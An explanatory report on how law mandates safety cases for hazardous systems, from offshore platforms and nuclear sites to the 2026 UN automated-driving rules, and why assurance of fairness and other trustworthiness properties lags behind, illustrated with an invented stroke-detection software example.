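# Safety Assurance Required by Law, and How It Differs from Assurance of Wider Trustworthiness

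## What safety, trustworthiness and assurance mean

Safety assurance means giving people good grounds to believe that a system will not cause unacceptable harm. In aviation, medicine, nuclear power and other hazardous fields, the law requires a named company or operator to do this before anyone uses the system, and allows someone else to refuse permission to use it. Systems that contain artificial intelligence (AI) can also treat groups of people unequally, produce results that nobody can explain, expose private data, or gradually weaken the judgement of the professionals who rely on them. Standards bodies and governments group these concerns with safety as "trustworthiness". The methods for showing that a system is trustworthy in this wider sense are newer than those for safety, and the legal duties are weaker.

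For example, a hospital might buy software to flag brain scans that look like a stroke, so that a radiologist (a doctor who specialises in reading scans) opens those first. To show that the software is safe, its maker would count the strokes it misses, work out what happens to those patients, and compare the result with some limit. To show that it is fair, the maker would have to compare how well it works for patients of different ages, sexes or ethnic origins, and decide which differences matter and how large a difference is acceptable. To show that it is understandable, the maker would have to say who needs to understand it, because a radiologist working at night and a patient's family need different explanations. Respect for doctors' judgement would be hard to show, because the damage might take years to appear, as radiologists gradually stop looking closely at unflagged scans.

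### Safety as engineers define it

Engineers usually define safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", so something can be safe without being free of danger. The definition comes from Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (2014), which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish for people who draft standards. ISO/IEC (1990) defined safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm". The change of adjective matters little, since the newer guide treats "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms.

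Harm here means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, which in practice means a condition of the system that can lead to harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how often people are exposed to the hazard, how often the hazardous event occurs, and whether anyone can still avoid or limit the harm.

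The main hazard with the stroke software is that it fails to flag a scan that shows a stroke. Suppose the hospital scans 500 stroke patients a year and the software misses 4% of them, or 20. In 15 of those cases, the radiologist reaches the scan in time anyway. The other five patients get treatment late because flagged scans have pushed theirs down the queue. Five late treatments a year is an estimate of the risk. To judge whether the software is safe, somebody must also decide whether that risk is tolerable given what the software does for everyone else, which more testing cannot settle.

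ISO/IEC base the decision about what level of risk is tolerable on the current values of society, the balance between absolute safety and what is achievable, the demands on the product, its suitability for its purpose, and cost. The tolerable level can therefore change, and they want people to review it when new technology makes a safer product affordable. The engineering definition of safety thus includes a value judgement, and anyone contrasting "objective" safety with "subjective" fairness has to account for it.

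Guide 51 also covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that the supplier did not intend but that results from readily predictable human behaviour. A tired radiologist skimming every unflagged scan would probably count. The guide also sets an order for reducing risk: first changing the design, then adding guards and protective devices, and only then relying on information for users. A line in the manual telling radiologists to read all scans with equal care could not replace a better design. ISO/IEC also discourage the word "safe" where it adds nothing, preferring "protective helmet" to "safety helmet", because readers are likely to take the word as a promise of no risk.

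A system is safety-critical if its failure or misbehaviour can kill or injure people, or badly damage property or the environment. The stroke software meets this definition even though it has no physical contact with patients.

### What trustworthiness adds

The 20 missed strokes may be unevenly distributed between ethnic groups. If 400 of the 500 patients belong to the majority and 100 to a minority, and the software misses 12 strokes in the larger group and 8 in the smaller, it misses 3% of strokes among majority patients and 8% among minority patients. The overall rate is still 4%, so the software meets a limit written for the hospital as a whole. A careful safety assessor might notice the difference, since Guide 51 calls for attention to different groups of users and to vulnerable consumers. But the assessor would judge whether the risk to each group is tolerable, and might accept 8%.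 The definition of safety does not include the comparison between groups that fairness requires.

Trustworthiness is the set of properties that justify relying on a system. Official lists of these properties differ, but they usually include safety, security, fairness, privacy, transparency, human oversight and accountability. In this report, "wider properties" means everything in that set except safety.

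The main European list comes from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which revised its draft after a consultation that drew more than 500 comments. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) contain seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
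- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

Safety has no heading to itself. It shares one with resilience, security, accuracy, reliability and the need for a fallback plan.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023). The first is validity and reliability, meaning that a system does the job it is meant for and keeps doing it. The other six are safety, security with resilience, accountability with transparency, explainability with interpretability, protection of privacy, and fairness, which includes keeping harmful bias under control. Validity and reliability are a necessary condition for the others, while accountability and transparency relate to all of them. Safety is a characteristic in its own right, and NIST gives it some priority, saying that risks of serious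 injury or death call for the most urgent attention and the most thorough process. NIST also advises AI developers to take cues from safety work in transport and healthcare. It defines a safe system as one that should not, under defined conditions, lead to a state that endangers life, health, property or the environment. This differs slightly from Guide 51's definition because it doesn't mention tolerable risk.

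ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022) defines the term more abstractly, as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". According to ISO/IEC JTC 1, a group in the two organisations' joint committee on information technology collected contributions and distilled their common elements into this definition. *Trustworthiness* also lists fifteen example characteristics, including accuracy, authenticity, safety, security and usability. Fairness is not among them, although the list is open and a stakeholder could well expect it.

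| Property | EU expert group | NIST | ISO/IEC vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Shares a requirement with robustness | A characteristic of its own | One of 15 examples |
| Security | Under robustness and safety | Paired with resilience | Example |
| Fairness | A requirement of its own | A characteristic of its own | Absent from the examples |
| Privacy | Paired with data governance | A characteristic of its own | Example |
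| Explanation | Under transparency | A characteristic of its own | Transparency only |
| Human oversight | Paired with human agency | No heading of its own | Controllability is the nearest example |
| Effects on society | Paired with the environment | No heading of its own | Absent from the examples |

Safety, security and privacy appear in all three lists. Fairness and human oversight, which matter a good deal for the stroke software, are included less consistently. Politics can also change what a list includes. FedScoop reported that the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its risk framework. NIST is now revising the framework, but the published version is still the one from 2023, which includes fairness.

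The most important words in the ISO definition are "stakeholders'" and "verifiable". "Stakeholders'" makes trustworthiness relative to particular people. The hospital, the radiologist and the patient may expect different things of the same software, and the definition does not rank their expectations. "Verifiable" means that people must be able to show that those expectations are met. ISO/IEC count a thing as verifiable if people can measure it or demonstrate it by objective evidence, so a stroke detector that is fair, but that nobody can show to be fair, falls short of trustworthiness on that point. This requirement is stricter than anything in either seven-item list, though NIST come close when they observe that it is difficult to tell whether an opaque system has the other characteristics.

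It is less clear how the properties combine. In practice they conflict. When data are sparse, for instance, techniques that protect privacy can make a model less accurate, which can affect its fairness. NIST acknowledge such conflicts, adding that analyses of them "do not answer questions about how to navigate the tradeoff". Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* that the literature usually expects a trustworthy system to satisfy all the properties at once.

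### An older grouping, and two communities

The practice of grouping safety with other desirable properties predates the present concern with AI. Computer scientists began work on a shared vocabulary for "dependability" in 1980, and *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out a mature version. It defines dependability as the ability to deliver service "that can justifiably be trusted", which covers availability, reliability, safety, integrity and maintainability. Security, which combines availability, integrity and confidentiality, overlaps with dependability. The paper defines safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment.

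Nearly everything in that scheme concerns failure, which Avižienis and colleagues define as a departure from correct service. A service can fail because it breaks its specification or because the specification described the system's function badly. Unfairness could count as the second kind of failure, since one could say that a specification which allowed an 8% miss rate in one group and 3% in another was a bad specification. But the scheme has no attribute for fairness, explanation or the skills of the people who work with the system, all of which came in later from ethics and law.

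*No Trust without regulation!* (Terrier, 2023), written by a research director at the French institute CEA List, describes two communities that still have very different cultures and little integration. The engineering side focuses on safety, reliability, cybersecurity and traceability, because it needs to certify systems. The usage side focuses on fairness, transparency and explanation, because it asks whether the public will and should accept those systems. Terrier thinks each side needs the other, but notes that the engineering view predominates once AI goes into critical systems that need approval. This is one engineer's view rather than a survey, but it fits the history, in which the tools for proving things to a regulator were developed on the engineering side.

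Lawyers add another meaning. *Legal Provocations for HCI* (Urquhart, McGarry and Crabtree, 2022) examines the European Commission's 2021 proposal for what became the EU AI Act. It concludes that trustworthiness in that text is fundamentally risk management, covering risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. On this reading, the law defines trustworthiness instead of leaving the definition to individual professionals.

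### Trust, trustworthiness and assurance

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, trust is an attitude that somebody has, while trustworthiness is a property of the person or thing they rely on. Avižienis and colleagues define trust in engineering terms as "accepted dependence". Trust can easily exist without trustworthiness, and trustworthiness without trust. A radiologist may accept dependence on a poor stroke detector because its display makes the results look certain, and another may ignore a very good one after it performs badly on a single night. A survey showing that 90% of the hospital's doctors trust the software would be evidence of the doctors' attitudes, not of the software's trustworthiness.

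Assurance should connect the two. It means both the grounds for justified confidence that a system has a stated property and the work of producing those grounds. The property has to be stated because nobody can assure "trustworthiness" in general, just as a doctor can't certify "health" without saying what they checked.

The grounds are often set out in an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a given property. The builder of a case starts from a goal, breaks it into claims about the system, and supports each claim with reasoning and records. An assurance case is called a safety case when the property is acceptable safety for a given use in a given setting. Safety cases came first. *Annexe 5*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, traces the method to safety-critical fields and applies it to other goals, including fairness. The guidance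 is now under review after a change in the law.

One of the ICO's sample claims for fairness is that the target variables, the quantities a model learns to predict, do not reflect structural bias or discrimination. For the stroke software, the target might be "stroke" as recorded in old hospital reports. If doctors used to overlook strokes in one group of patients, the software would learn to repeat that error and still score well when tested against the same records. A serious fairness case would therefore have to document where the labels came from and who rechecked them. The form of argument used for safety can thus be applied to fairness with little difficulty. The reason regulators so often demand safety cases but not fairness cases needs more explanation.

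### Six parts of a mandated regime

A legal regime for safety needs more than a good argument. It has six working parts, and they serve as the yardstick for any comparison with the wider properties:

1. Duty: the law names a party, the duty holder, who must show that the system is acceptably safe.
2. Acceptance criterion: a rule says how much remaining risk is good enough.
3. Argument: the duty holder explains why the system meets the criterion.
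4. Evidence: tests, analyses and records support each step of that explanation.
5. Independent judge: somebody other than the duty holder examines the case and can refuse it.
6. Follow-up in service: after approval, the duty holder watches how the system behaves and acts if it does worse than the argument assumed.

The parts depend on one another. If the maker of the stroke software has a duty to show fairness but no criterion to meet, it can report miss rates of 8% and 3% and nobody can call that a failure. If there is a criterion but no judge with the power to refuse approval, the maker decides for itself whether it has met the criterion. Without follow-up, a hospital can switch to a new scanner with slightly different images, and the approval can remain in place even though the test results no longer apply.

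By this measure, the published lists supply rather little. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) is "for voluntary use" and leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement. The EU expert group turned its requirements into a checklist in 2020, which the European Commission describes as a self-assessment for developers and organisations that use AI. Both help with argument and evidence by giving people things to examine and record, but neither creates a duty, a fixed criterion or a judge. By contrast, a software architect for driver-assistance systems interviewed by Bosch and colleagues works to a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one failure in a hundred million hours. None of the three lists sets a comparable figure for fairness.

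The lists do not make trustworthiness assurance mandatory, but laws can, and the EU AI Act attempts to. The common summary, that the law mandates safety assurance but not trustworthiness assurance, is therefore inexact. A more exact account has to cover which of the six parts exist for each wider property, in which sectors and under which laws. It also has to distinguish duties that already apply from those that legislators have adopted but that do not yet apply, and both from methods that engineers use by choice.

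## How the law makes someone prove that a system is safe

Lawmakers can try to make a hazardous system safe by prescribing specific measures or by setting a goal for its risk. Under a prescriptive law, a company must fit a particular device or pass a particular test. A goal-setting law lets the company choose how to reduce the risk, but requires it to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Safety cases belong mainly to goal-setting law, because a company that only has to follow a list of rules has little need to argue that its system is safe.

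A prescriptive rule might require the wall between an oil platform's gas compressors and its control room to resist fire for two hours. An inspector can check that from a certificate, a small company knows what to buy, and a court can easily tell whether somebody broke the rule. But whoever wrote the rule had to guess the accident in advance. If gas explodes and blows the wall down, the people in the control room die even though the company complied with the law. Under a goal-setting law, the company would have to work out what could happen to the control room, including explosions, and then justify a stronger wall, a different layout or a smaller stock of gas. This costs more. It is also harder to judge, because the inspector needs to understand explosion modelling and competent engineers may disagree about the answer.

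A prescriptive rule also rests on an unstated argument, in this case that two hours of fire resistance gives people enough time to escape. The drafters made that argument once for every platform, and companies can comply without knowing it. Goal-setting law requires each company to make the argument for its own platform, which it knows best but also has the strongest interest in finding safe. An independent assessor therefore matters more under goal-setting law, and needs more skill.

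### Piper Alpha and the move to safety cases

Britain began to favour goals over detailed rules before its worst offshore disaster. In 1972 a committee under Lord Robens told the government that the country had too much safety law, and that so much detail encouraged people to think of safety as the inspectors' responsibility. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 then placed broad duties on employers. But detailed regulations from the 1970s still governed much of the equipment used offshore.

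Occidental Petroleum operated the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea, about 190 km north-east of Aberdeen. On 6 July 1988 maintenance workers removed a safety valve from one of its pumps and covered the opening with a metal plate. The night shift did not know that the valve was missing. When a second pump stopped that evening, they started the one without a valve. The public inquiry concluded that this was the most likely cause of the gas leak and explosion. The platform's firewalls could withstand fire but not a blast. Staff had switched the fire pumps to manual control to protect divers near the water intakes, and nobody could reach the pumps to start them. Many of the crew waited in the accommodation block for helicopters that could not land, and smoke killed most of those who stayed. The disaster killed 167 people, including two from a rescue boat.

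Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the inquiry, reported in November 1990. Inspectors from the Department of Energy had visited Piper Alpha the month before the fire, and he judged their inspections too superficial to test how Occidental managed safety. He also criticised regulations that prescribed solutions instead of setting objectives, because technology overtook them and companies could come to put compliance ahead of safety. Among his 106 recommendations, all of which the government accepted, he proposed that the operator of every installation submit a safety case, mainly to assure the company itself that its operations were safe and secondarily to demonstrate this to a regulator. He also proposed moving offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator.

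The first offshore safety case regulations followed in 1992. Ministers replaced them in 2005, and did so again for most installations in 2015 to carry out an EU directive that followed the Deepwater Horizon blowout in the Gulf of Mexico. No fire or explosion on a British platform since 1988 has killed anywhere near as many people as the Piper Alpha disaster. This is only weak evidence that safety cases work, because such disasters were rare before 1988 too, and other things changed at the same time. In 1989, for example, the government required emergency shutdown valves on pipelines connected to platforms. That was an old-fashioned prescriptive rule, and a sensible one, because oil and gas from connected pipelines had fed the Piper Alpha fire.

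### The offshore regime, part by part

*The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* contain all six parts of a mandated regime. They place the duty on the operator of a production platform, or on the owner of any other installation, such as a mobile drilling rig. The judge is a "competent authority", which for oil and gas is HSE and the responsible minister acting jointly.

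An operator must not run a production platform until it has prepared a safety case, sent it to the authority at least six months in advance, and received the authority's acceptance. The owner of a drilling rig needs the same acceptance before moving the rig into position to work, and must send the case three months ahead. The authority can shorten these periods. For a new production platform, the operator must also notify the authority of the design earlier, leaving itself time to take account of anything the authority raises within three months. Early notification matters because changing the design, for example by moving a control room, costs much less before the platform is built.

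In the safety case, the duty holder must demonstrate that its management system is adequate to keep it within the law and to control its contractors, and that it has arrangements for audit. It must also demonstrate that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, assessed how likely each accident is and what would follow, and chosen suitable measures to control the risks. Major accidents include fires, explosions, loss of control of a well and releases of dangerous substances that kill or seriously injure people, or could well do so. A schedule requires about two dozen further kinds of detail, including the largest number of people on board, the limits for safe operation, the equipment for controlling wells, and a summary of how workers took part in preparing the case. The operator must also describe a temporary refuge, the routes to it, the means of leaving the platform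 from there, and the facilities inside for monitoring and controlling the emergency. On Piper Alpha, the accommodation block had served as a refuge, although no one had shown that people could survive in it.

The duty holder must set up a scheme under which an independent and competent "verifier" examines the critical parts of the installation, tests them where appropriate, and reports what needs fixing, so the authority does not have to rely on the duty holder's word about the equipment. The verifier must not have been responsible for anything they examine, and must be sufficiently independent of the management that was responsible for it. The duty holder must record any reservations the verifier has about the scheme or the list of critical parts. Critical parts can include computer programs, so a machine-learned gas detector whose failure could contribute substantially to an explosion would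 need this examination.

Once the authority accepts a safety case, the duty holder must follow the procedures in it that affect health, safety or the environment. From then on, the duty holder must review the whole case at least every five years and send the authority a summary of each review. A material change to the installation requires a revised case, which takes effect only when the authority accepts it. The authority can also order revisions. If it rejects the revisions it ordered, it can suspend the safety case, and the platform must then stop operating. It can separately prohibit operation if it considers the measures against major accidents insufficient. Duty holders can appeal to the minister, but the authority's decision stands during the appeal.

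Breaking the regulations is a crime. The more serious cases are tried on indictment, with a maximum penalty of two years in prison, a fine, or both. An operator that departed from the procedures in its safety case has a defence if following them would have been worse for people's safety and it had no time to revise the safety case. This exception is sensible because the people who write emergency procedures can't foresee every emergency.

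These requirements still concern safety. According to Oil and Gas UK Environmental Legislation's *Environmental Component of the Safety Case*, their primary aim is to reduce the risk that major accidents pose to the workforce, and an additional aim is to protect the sea and coastal economies. A platform operator can have its safety case accepted without showing, for instance, that its software treats workers fairly.

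### Nuclear site licences

Britain's nuclear regime relies on the same kind of argument but organises the permissions differently. Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, nobody may operate a nuclear power station without a site licence. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) grants the licence and attaches a standard set of 36 conditions. Condition 23 requires the licensee to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and to identify the limits within which that operation must stay. Condition 14 covers how the licensee produces and assesses its safety cases, condition 15 periodic reviews, and condition 22 modifications to existing plant.

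Offshore, the regulations list the contents of the safety case and state when the operator needs acceptance. On a nuclear site, many conditions instead require the licensee to make "adequate arrangements", for example for sorting modifications by how much they could affect safety. ONR can then specify steps that the licensee may not take without its consent, such as restarting a reactor after a long maintenance shutdown. This lets ONR control the most important changes without having to approve every minor one. The licensee must also have a nuclear safety committee to advise it on its own proposals, so they are challenged before they reach ONR. Major periodic reviews usually take place every ten years on nuclear sites and at least every five years offshore, but inspection and the approval of changes continue in between.

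This flexibility suits a few large sites with expert operators and an expert regulator. It would suit thousands of small software suppliers less well, because the regulator must know each licensee's arrangements in detail before deciding which to trust.

### How much risk is acceptable

An operator that has identified every hazard on its platform must still decide when to stop spending money on them. British law usually sets that limit with the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers know the equivalent test for risk as ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". Under the 2015 regulations, an operator whose activity significantly increases the risk of a major accident must reduce that risk to as low as is reasonably practicable, if necessary by suspending the activity.

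The standard interpretation of "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case. Mr Edwards, a miner, died when an unsupported part of a mine roadway collapsed. The Coal Board argued that it could not reasonably be expected to support every roadway in every mine, but the court found against it. Lord Justice Asquith explained that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and may decline a safeguard only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant in relation to the sacrifice. The Coal Board had to show this disproportion, and the 1974 Act likewise makes an accused employer prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

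The test of gross disproportion deliberately gives safety more weight than ordinary cost-benefit analysis does. If a safeguard costs £2 million and brings £1 million of benefit, an economist would normally advise against buying it. Under ALARP, the company may well have to buy it, because a cost of twice the benefit is not necessarily grossly disproportionate.

HSE supplemented this test with numbers in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). They apply to one person's chance of being killed in a year:

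| Yearly risk of death to one person | How HSE generally treats it |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker | Unacceptable except in exceptional circumstances |
| Above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public exposed to somebody else's activity | Unacceptable except in exceptional circumstances |
| Between that limit and 1 in a million | Tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable |
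| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable, usually with no further action beyond maintaining precautions |

The limit for workers is quite lenient. Somebody who worked at a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year for 40 years would have about a 4% chance of dying from the job. Most of the protection therefore has to come from the duty to keep reducing risks that are already under the limit. HSE also suggested that an accident that might kill 50 or more people should have a yearly probability below 1 in 5,000. These figures are guidelines for judgement, and a company does not satisfy the law merely by falling under the upper limit. Aviation regulators, by contrast, set probability targets for failures of particular aircraft systems.

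As a simplified example, suppose that 100 people are on a platform at any time, and that the operator expects a fire once in 2,000 years that would kill 10 of them. A worker who spends half the year on board has a yearly risk of death from this fire of 1/2,000 × 10/100 × 1/2, or 1 in 40,000. This risk is between the limits, so the operator must look for ways to reduce it further.

An extra shutdown valve would cost £500,000 over 25 years and make the fire five times rarer, or once in 10,000 years. The operator works out the benefit as follows:

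- Deaths prevented in 25 years: 10 × (1/2,000 − 1/10,000) × 25 = 0.1.
- Value of preventing them, at £2 million per death: £200,000.
- Cost divided by benefit: £500,000 / £200,000 = 2.5.

The operator would leave the valve out on an ordinary cost-benefit test, but should probably buy it under ALARP. HSE has no fixed formula for gross disproportion, but its guidance mentions factors of up to 3 for risks to workers and up to 10 for high risks to the public, taken from the 1980s inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. If the valve cost £3 million, the ratio of cost to benefit would be 15, and the operator would have a good argument for refusing.

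That refusal would depend heavily on the estimate of one fire in 2,000 years, which nobody can check by watching a single platform. If the fire were five times as likely, the £3 million valve would cost only three times its benefit. The calculation also leaves out injuries, pollution and the loss of the platform. HSE therefore expects companies to start with established good practice, and does not accept a cost-benefit calculation alone as a reason for doing less.

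Companies complain that under ALARP they cannot know in advance whether they have done enough, since a court may decide only after an accident. The European Commission thought the test too weak and argued before the European Court of Justice that European law required employers to ensure safety without the qualification "reasonably practicable", but the court dismissed its case in 2007. Parliament had imposed the duty to control risk without agreeing a precise threshold, and courts and regulators gave "reasonably practicable" its content over decades, through particular cases, published guidance and accumulated good practice. This matters for a comparison with fairness or privacy because it shows that an imprecise criterion can support a binding duty, provided that somebody has the power and expertise to apply it.

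### The 2026 UN rules on automated driving

Vehicle law has traditionally been prescriptive, with tests for brakes, lights and seat belts that a car either passes or fails. The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations took a different approach to automated driving systems. On 24 June 2026 it adopted the first global regulations for cars that can handle the whole driving task, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). It adopted two instruments with closely matched technical content, a UN Regulation and a global technical regulation, because countries belong to two different treaties on vehicle rules.

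The UN Regulation and the Global Technical Regulation (GTR) on automated driving systems both cover systems that perform the entire driving task under conditions their maker specifies, such as on motorways. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a legal analysis of the drafts, this includes systems that let the driver look away but may ask them to resume driving. Neither regulation covers adaptive cruise control or similar driver assistance. The UN Regulation, No. 185, applies to cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles.

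A fixed set of tests would not prove much about these systems. A maker that knew the tests could tune its software to pass them, and vehicles would still meet situations on the road that the tests didn't cover. Makers also can't simply count deaths on the road. If careful drivers caused one death per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death before statistics alone gave 95% confidence that it was at least as safe. After any significant software update, it would be unclear whether those miles still counted.

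The drafters therefore relied mainly on argument and supervision. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained in March 2026 that the texts rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), another law firm's analysis, likewise contrasts the safety case with a single performance figure.

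The safety management system is the maker's organisation and procedures for finding and controlling risks, from development until the vehicles are taken out of use. UN News reports that makers must have it audited. Like the management system on an oil platform, it lets the regulator examine how the company manages risk as well as the product. A company might produce one good version of its software by luck, but it is unlikely to keep producing good updates for ten years without a sound process.

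The safety case concerns the driving system itself. According to Inside Global Tech, the system must be able to avoid collisions, obey traffic law, fall back to a safe state when something goes wrong, and manage the transfer of control to and from a human driver. It must also guard against foreseeable misuse, for example by disabling the manual controls while it is driving. The evidence should come from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and the authority audits whether the maker's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions.

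Evidence from a simulation is only as good as the model behind it, a difficulty that offshore engineers also know from explosion models. For example, if a simulator draws rain that the car's cameras can see through more easily than real rain, a million simulated miles in bad weather would make the system look safer than it is. Makers must therefore show that their test environments, including the virtual ones, meet credibility criteria. One way is to run the same manoeuvre in the simulator and on a track and compare the results. The draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) contains a framework for assessing the credibility of simulations and advice on the tests that an authority can run to confirm the maker's findings. The guidance explains the rules without adding obligations.

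The acceptance criterion is stated in two ways. The system must pose no unreasonable risk, and it must drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver. That driver is a more demanding benchmark than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. But there is no register of competent and careful drivers from which to calculate an accident rate. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats this driver as a general comparator. Makers would explain how they define and apply it, taking account of national differences, and could choose among several methods, with none presumed better than the others. One maker might model how quickly an attentive driver brakes for a child stepping into the road, while another might compare accident statistics. The authority would then have to judge the maker's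 definition of the benchmark as well as the system's performance against it. The benchmark also differs from ALARP, because it does not by itself require a maker whose system matches a careful driver to keep looking for safeguards it could reasonably afford.

Once the cars are on the road, makers must also monitor how their systems perform and report what they find, and vehicles must carry a device that records safety-relevant data. The January draft required reports of "critical" and "significant" occurrences, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The guidance includes reporting templates and thresholds for the critical ones. An authority that receives reports from several makers could notice patterns that no single maker would see, such as repeated failures near roadworks.

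### Where the UN rules bind

The two instruments have very different legal effects:

| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global technical regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Parties include | EU, Japan, South Korea | US, China, Canada |
| Effect | Binding where a party applies it | Template for national rules |
| Who reviews the safety case | An authority that approves vehicle types | Depends on national law |
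| Position in early December 2026 | Adopted by the Forum but not yet in force | Adopted by the Forum, with no direct effect on makers |

The UN Regulation will enter into force around 30 January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of the parties to the 1958 Agreement object. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July 2026, gives them six months to do so. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) also gives January 2027. UN News expected the rules to enter into force in about a month, which was too early for the UN Regulation. The regulation will not bind parties that have objected or announced that they will not begin applying it when it enters into force. Elsewhere, makers will benefit from mutual recognition, because countries applying the regulation accept each other's approvals.

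The global technical regulation needs a further step in each country. According to *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, each party is expected to start a process to adopt some or all of the text into its own rules. A party that decides it can't gives the Forum its reason in writing. The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving in force in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech, so American makers could treat the new text as a guide to possible future US rules or follow it to sell abroad.

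China is moving towards a mandatory standard of its own. Beijing Daily's *中国牵头制定 全球首个自动驾驶全球技术法规获批* (2026) reported in June that officials had finished drafting it and were seeking approval. The draft covers the core of the global text but adds more detailed requirements for different levels of automation and a uniform set of test scenarios. China thus intends to combine the goal-setting approach with some prescriptive tests. That could make approvals easier to compare, although makers would again know some of the tests in advance.

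The EU required this kind of proof before the Forum did. Its approval rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, require makers to document that the driving system poses no unreasonable safety risks to occupants and other road users, and to have a safety management system.

Safety also defines the scope of the UN rules. The main exception is cybersecurity, which Inside Global Tech lists among the technical requirements, though it affects safety too because an attacker could cause a crash. The requirements for clear communication with the user also serve safe driving, and do not give an injured pedestrian a right to an explanation. Proposed wording for the guidance, as summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, limits safety risk management to safety risks, excluding financial, legal, economic and reputational ones. If a robotaxi fleet was twice as likely to hit a pedestrian in a wheelchair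 as one on foot, an authority could refuse approval on finding the risk to wheelchair users unreasonable. As with the stroke software, a duty to reduce the difference itself would have to come from another law.

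## How a safety case argues, and how it can fail

The regulators of oil platforms, nuclear sites and automated cars all rely on safety cases, so it matters greatly whether the reasoning in them is sound. An operator can submit thousands of pages of test results without explaining why they show acceptable safety. Tim Kelly, a computer scientist at the University of York who developed much of the theory, warned against this. The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, guidance from Britain's military aviation regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, summarises his view that a safety argument is unfounded without evidence to support it, and that no amount of evidence removes the need for an argument explaining it.

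### The parts of the argument

The writer of a safety case starts with a top claim, usually that the system is acceptably safe. This claim means little without context, which includes what the system is, who will use it, where, and how much risk is acceptable. A helicopter that is safe for carrying passengers between airports may not be safe for landing on a ship at night. The writer then chooses a strategy for dividing the top claim into sub-claims that are easier to check, such as taking the hazards one at a time. The division continues until each sub-claim is narrow enough for a test report, an analysis or a service record to support it directly. The writer also makes assumptions along the way and should state them.

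Engineers used to write safety arguments as ordinary prose. *Safety Case Development* notes that in a large system, the volume of detailed analysis can obscure the main argument. In the 1990s researchers at York therefore developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which shows the argument as a diagram. Rectangles contain the claims, which GSN calls goals. Parallelograms contain strategies, circles contain evidence, rounded boxes contain context, and ovals marked "A" contain assumptions. Arrows run from each claim down to whatever supports it.

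Adelard, a London consultancy, developed an alternative called Claims-Arguments-Evidence. Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra, in *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, trace it to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who studied how people justify claims. Toulmin separated the facts behind a claim from the "warrant", the rule for inferring the claim from those facts, and from the "backing", the reasons for trusting that rule. In Adelard's scheme, the facts are the evidence, and the warrant and its backing make up the argument. For example, a maker might test its stroke software on old scans and claim that it will miss few strokes next year. The test results are the evidence. The warrant is that results on old scans predict results on new ones, which holds only if the patients, the scanner and the software stay much the same. People often leave the warrant unstated because it seems obvious, and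 reviewers then have no stated warrant to question.

### A safety argument for the stroke software

This fragment shows what the argument might look like for the hospital in the earlier example. The details are invented, and a real case would cover many more hazards.

- Top claim: version 3.1 of the software is acceptably safe for ordering the queue of head scans in this hospital.
  - Context: the hospital treats 500 stroke patients a year, and a radiologist still reads every scan.
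  - Context: the hospital will accept late treatment of up to eight stroke patients a year because of the software, since many others will get treatment sooner.
  - Strategy: argue over each hazard that staff identified in a workshop.
  - Sub-claim about missed strokes: the software fails to flag at most 5% of the scans that show a stroke.
    - Evidence: a test on 2,000 stroke scans from the past four years, of which the software missed 80.
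  - Sub-claim about delayed reading: at most 30% of the missed strokes wait too long for a radiologist.
    - Evidence: queue records from an eight-week trial, in which 25% of 2,400 unflagged scans waited more than 45 minutes, the longest wait the stroke doctors consider safe.
    - Assumption: scans with a missed stroke wait about as long as other unflagged scans.

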